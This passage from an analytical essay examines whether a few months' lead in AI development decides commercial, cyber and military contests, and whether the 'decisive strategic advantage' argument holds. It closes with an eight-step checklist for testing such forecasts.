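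Imitation makes a lead harder to keep. Gan notes that if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and a lab that delayed publishing would gain a head start only as long as the delay. The best evidence here that leads have been short is how quickly open-weight models have caught up. But that evidence concerns capabilities that many labs could reproduce, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that leading companies may be able to keep some advances to themselves, which would slow the followers.

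### Product markets

The winner of a research race still has to sell something. A market is steep if customers buy only the best product and can't easily switch, and shallow if buyers have different tastes, rivals copy quickly and switching is easy.

Switching costs can keep a developer ahead after a rival catches up. In a simple calculation, one developer has the whole market for four months before a rival offers an equally good product. From then on, some customers review their choice each month and split evenly between the two products. If 5% review it each month, the first developer still has about 84% of the market a year after its launch. If 30% do, the same four-month lead leaves it with about 55%.

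Whether customers notice a better model also depends on what they use it for. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and cares about its accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so in the long run a cheap model serves almost as well as the best one. The other wants to give the model the longest task it can finish with an acceptable error rate, and keeps gaining from larger models. A developer could therefore lose its advantage with the first engineer but keep it with the second.

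Arena votes in November 2026 suggest that the leading model for everyday chat has only a slight edge, since the top two would split a head-to-head vote about 51 to 49. These votes measure which answer people prefer at the moment of choice, without accounting for prices, contracts or habits, so they are weak evidence about who will have the most customers.

### Cyber attack and defence

In a cyberattack, the number of attempts can matter more than the quality of either side. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the defender buys a better AI system that halves that chance to 0.5%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach falls from 63% to 39%. Over 1,000 attempts, it stays above 99%.

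However, attempts are rarely independent. Repairing a flaw stops every attack that relied on it, so a defender with a small lead in finding flaws could protect many systems at once. If the attacker finds the flaw first, many systems are vulnerable at once, and how long that lead matters depends on how quickly defenders repair them.

Fogelson and colleagues distinguish harms that need only a fixed level of skill, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, from those that depend on being ahead, such as adapting to active defenders. Developers with small budgets will eventually reach any fixed level, so a lead there only provides extra time. They also note that attack and defence may not improve on the same scale. A forecaster can't combine a 20% lead in finding flaws and a 20% lead in repairing them into one ratio without evidence about how they trade off.

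The strongest recent evidence of steepness is the AI Security Institute's 2026 test, in which GPT-6 Astra solved a simulated attack in every completed run and its predecessor never solved it. The test measured success at a task, so estimating m for cyber conflict would require many contests between AI attackers and AI defenders with known differences in compute or skill.

### War

Estimates of m from past battles range from about 0.5 for numbers of soldiers to 3.4 for a composite measure of combat power. Neither estimate applies directly to compute, so suppose that doubling a state's compute raised its combat power by 7%. An m of 3.4 for combat power would then correspond to an m of 0.34 for compute, and a four-month lead would give that state a 55% chance of winning a battle. The 7% is invented, but anyone who forecasts a war from a lead in AI needs a figure like it, and that figure depends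 on how fast a state can turn software into weapons, production and trained units.

Luck averages out over a war of many engagements, but the weaker side can still avoid defeat if it has refuges, allies or weapons that survive a first strike.

Recent papers on races between states cover the prize in more detail than the fighting. Roussel and colleagues represent the winner's advantage with a single number, which includes how quickly the winner could turn superintelligence into military power. Neither they nor Armstrong and colleagues use results from wars.

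The length of a lead can also depend on what rivals know. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, study agreements that states could enforce with verification hardware on AI chips. They put the chance that the first state to break an agreement wins the race at close to 50% if others detect the breach quickly, and much higher if it has time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that slow detection can also keep a race going forever, because a firm that stops gains little until its rival notices.

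### The dispute over small AI leads

The argument that a small lead would be decisive assumes, as Armstrong and colleagues do openly, that the first AI of a certain kind will be powerful enough to transform the world. If AI speeds up AI research, a rival four months behind may have much weaker systems when the leader finishes. The leader could then use its systems to stop the rival from ever finishing. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the extreme version a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to achieve complete world domination. The race would be decided once, so luck would not average out and the follower would have no chance to recover. On this view, it matters little that followers have always caught up before, because no earlier lead gave anyone the power to stop them.

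Roussel and colleagues cite James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who used this reasoning in 2025 to argue against a one-sided ban on superintelligence, which he said would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that a government should race, while granting key parts of its supporters' outlook. Roussel and colleagues credit them with important challenges to the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. The work of Fogelson and colleagues gives one reason to doubt that assumption, since export controls on chips only delay a rival where a fixed level of capability is enough. Gan adds a commercial reason, that customers can switch to a later model.

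The two sides can agree on the size of the lead and the growth of compute but reach opposite forecasts because they disagree about k. For a four-month lead to give a 90% chance against one rival, k must be 0.55 per month, which corresponds to m = 4.1 if compute grows fivefold a year. At that growth rate, a 90% chance requires a 16-month lead if m = 1. At Gan's k of 0.075, it requires a 29-month lead.

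The disagreement is about whether the leader can do something within four months that the follower can't undo afterwards. If it can, each month of lead matters a great deal and k is high, but k is low if the follower can copy the result, win back customers or deter an attack. The record of fast imitation supports a low k for ordinary products and research results. It is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research, since nobody has been through one. It is reasonable to give a four-month leader about a 55% to 65% chance of winning the next product or research milestone. A forecast of 90% needs a specific account of how the leader would make its win permanent, and the odds then depend mostly on how believable that account is.

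### How to test a forecast

1. Pin down the prize and the date. "Wins the AI race" could mean training a certain model first, having the largest revenue in 2030 or being able to dictate terms to other states. One lead can imply very different odds for these.

2. Put the lead on one scale, with a range. If the forecaster gives it in months, convert it into a compute ratio with the growth factor, then try another measure, such as research compute or expected finishing dates. If the measures disagree about who is ahead, the forecast needs to justify its choice of measure before anything else.

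3. Work out which m the forecaster has used, by dividing the log-odds by the logarithm of the input ratio. A 90% forecast from a four-month lead at fivefold growth implies m = 4.1. From a one-month lead, it implies m = 16.

4. Find out where that value comes from. An m that somebody estimated from the results of comparable contests is worth much more than one that makes a model match assumed behaviour, as Gan's does, or one that an author picked to draw a chart. If the contests were single games or single product choices, adjust m for the number of rounds.

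5. Rerun the forecast at several values of m. For the four-month lead, the leader's chance is 53% at m = 0.25, 57% at 0.5, 63% at 1, 75% at 2 and 94% at 5. If you have to give one number, average the chances, not the values of m. Equal weights on 0.5, 1 and 5 give 71%, while the average m of 2.17 would give 76%.

6. Put in the other rivals. With two level rivals instead of one, the 63% at m = 1 becomes 46%, and the 94% at m = 5 becomes 88%.

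7. Check the decision as well as the odds. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the advice to a state can switch from racing to pausing when σ goes from 0.1 to 0.2. If a policy is right only above m = 4, its supporters have to defend m = 4, and more evidence about the size of the lead won't help them.

8. Agree in advance on results that would count against the forecast. Pick a series of smaller contests with leads of about four months, such as which developer first reaches each of ten published milestones. The leader should win at least nine of ten about 87% of the time if m is 5, and about 7% of the time if m is 1. Ten contests can therefore separate those two claims. To tell m = 0.5 from m = 1 you would need about 460.
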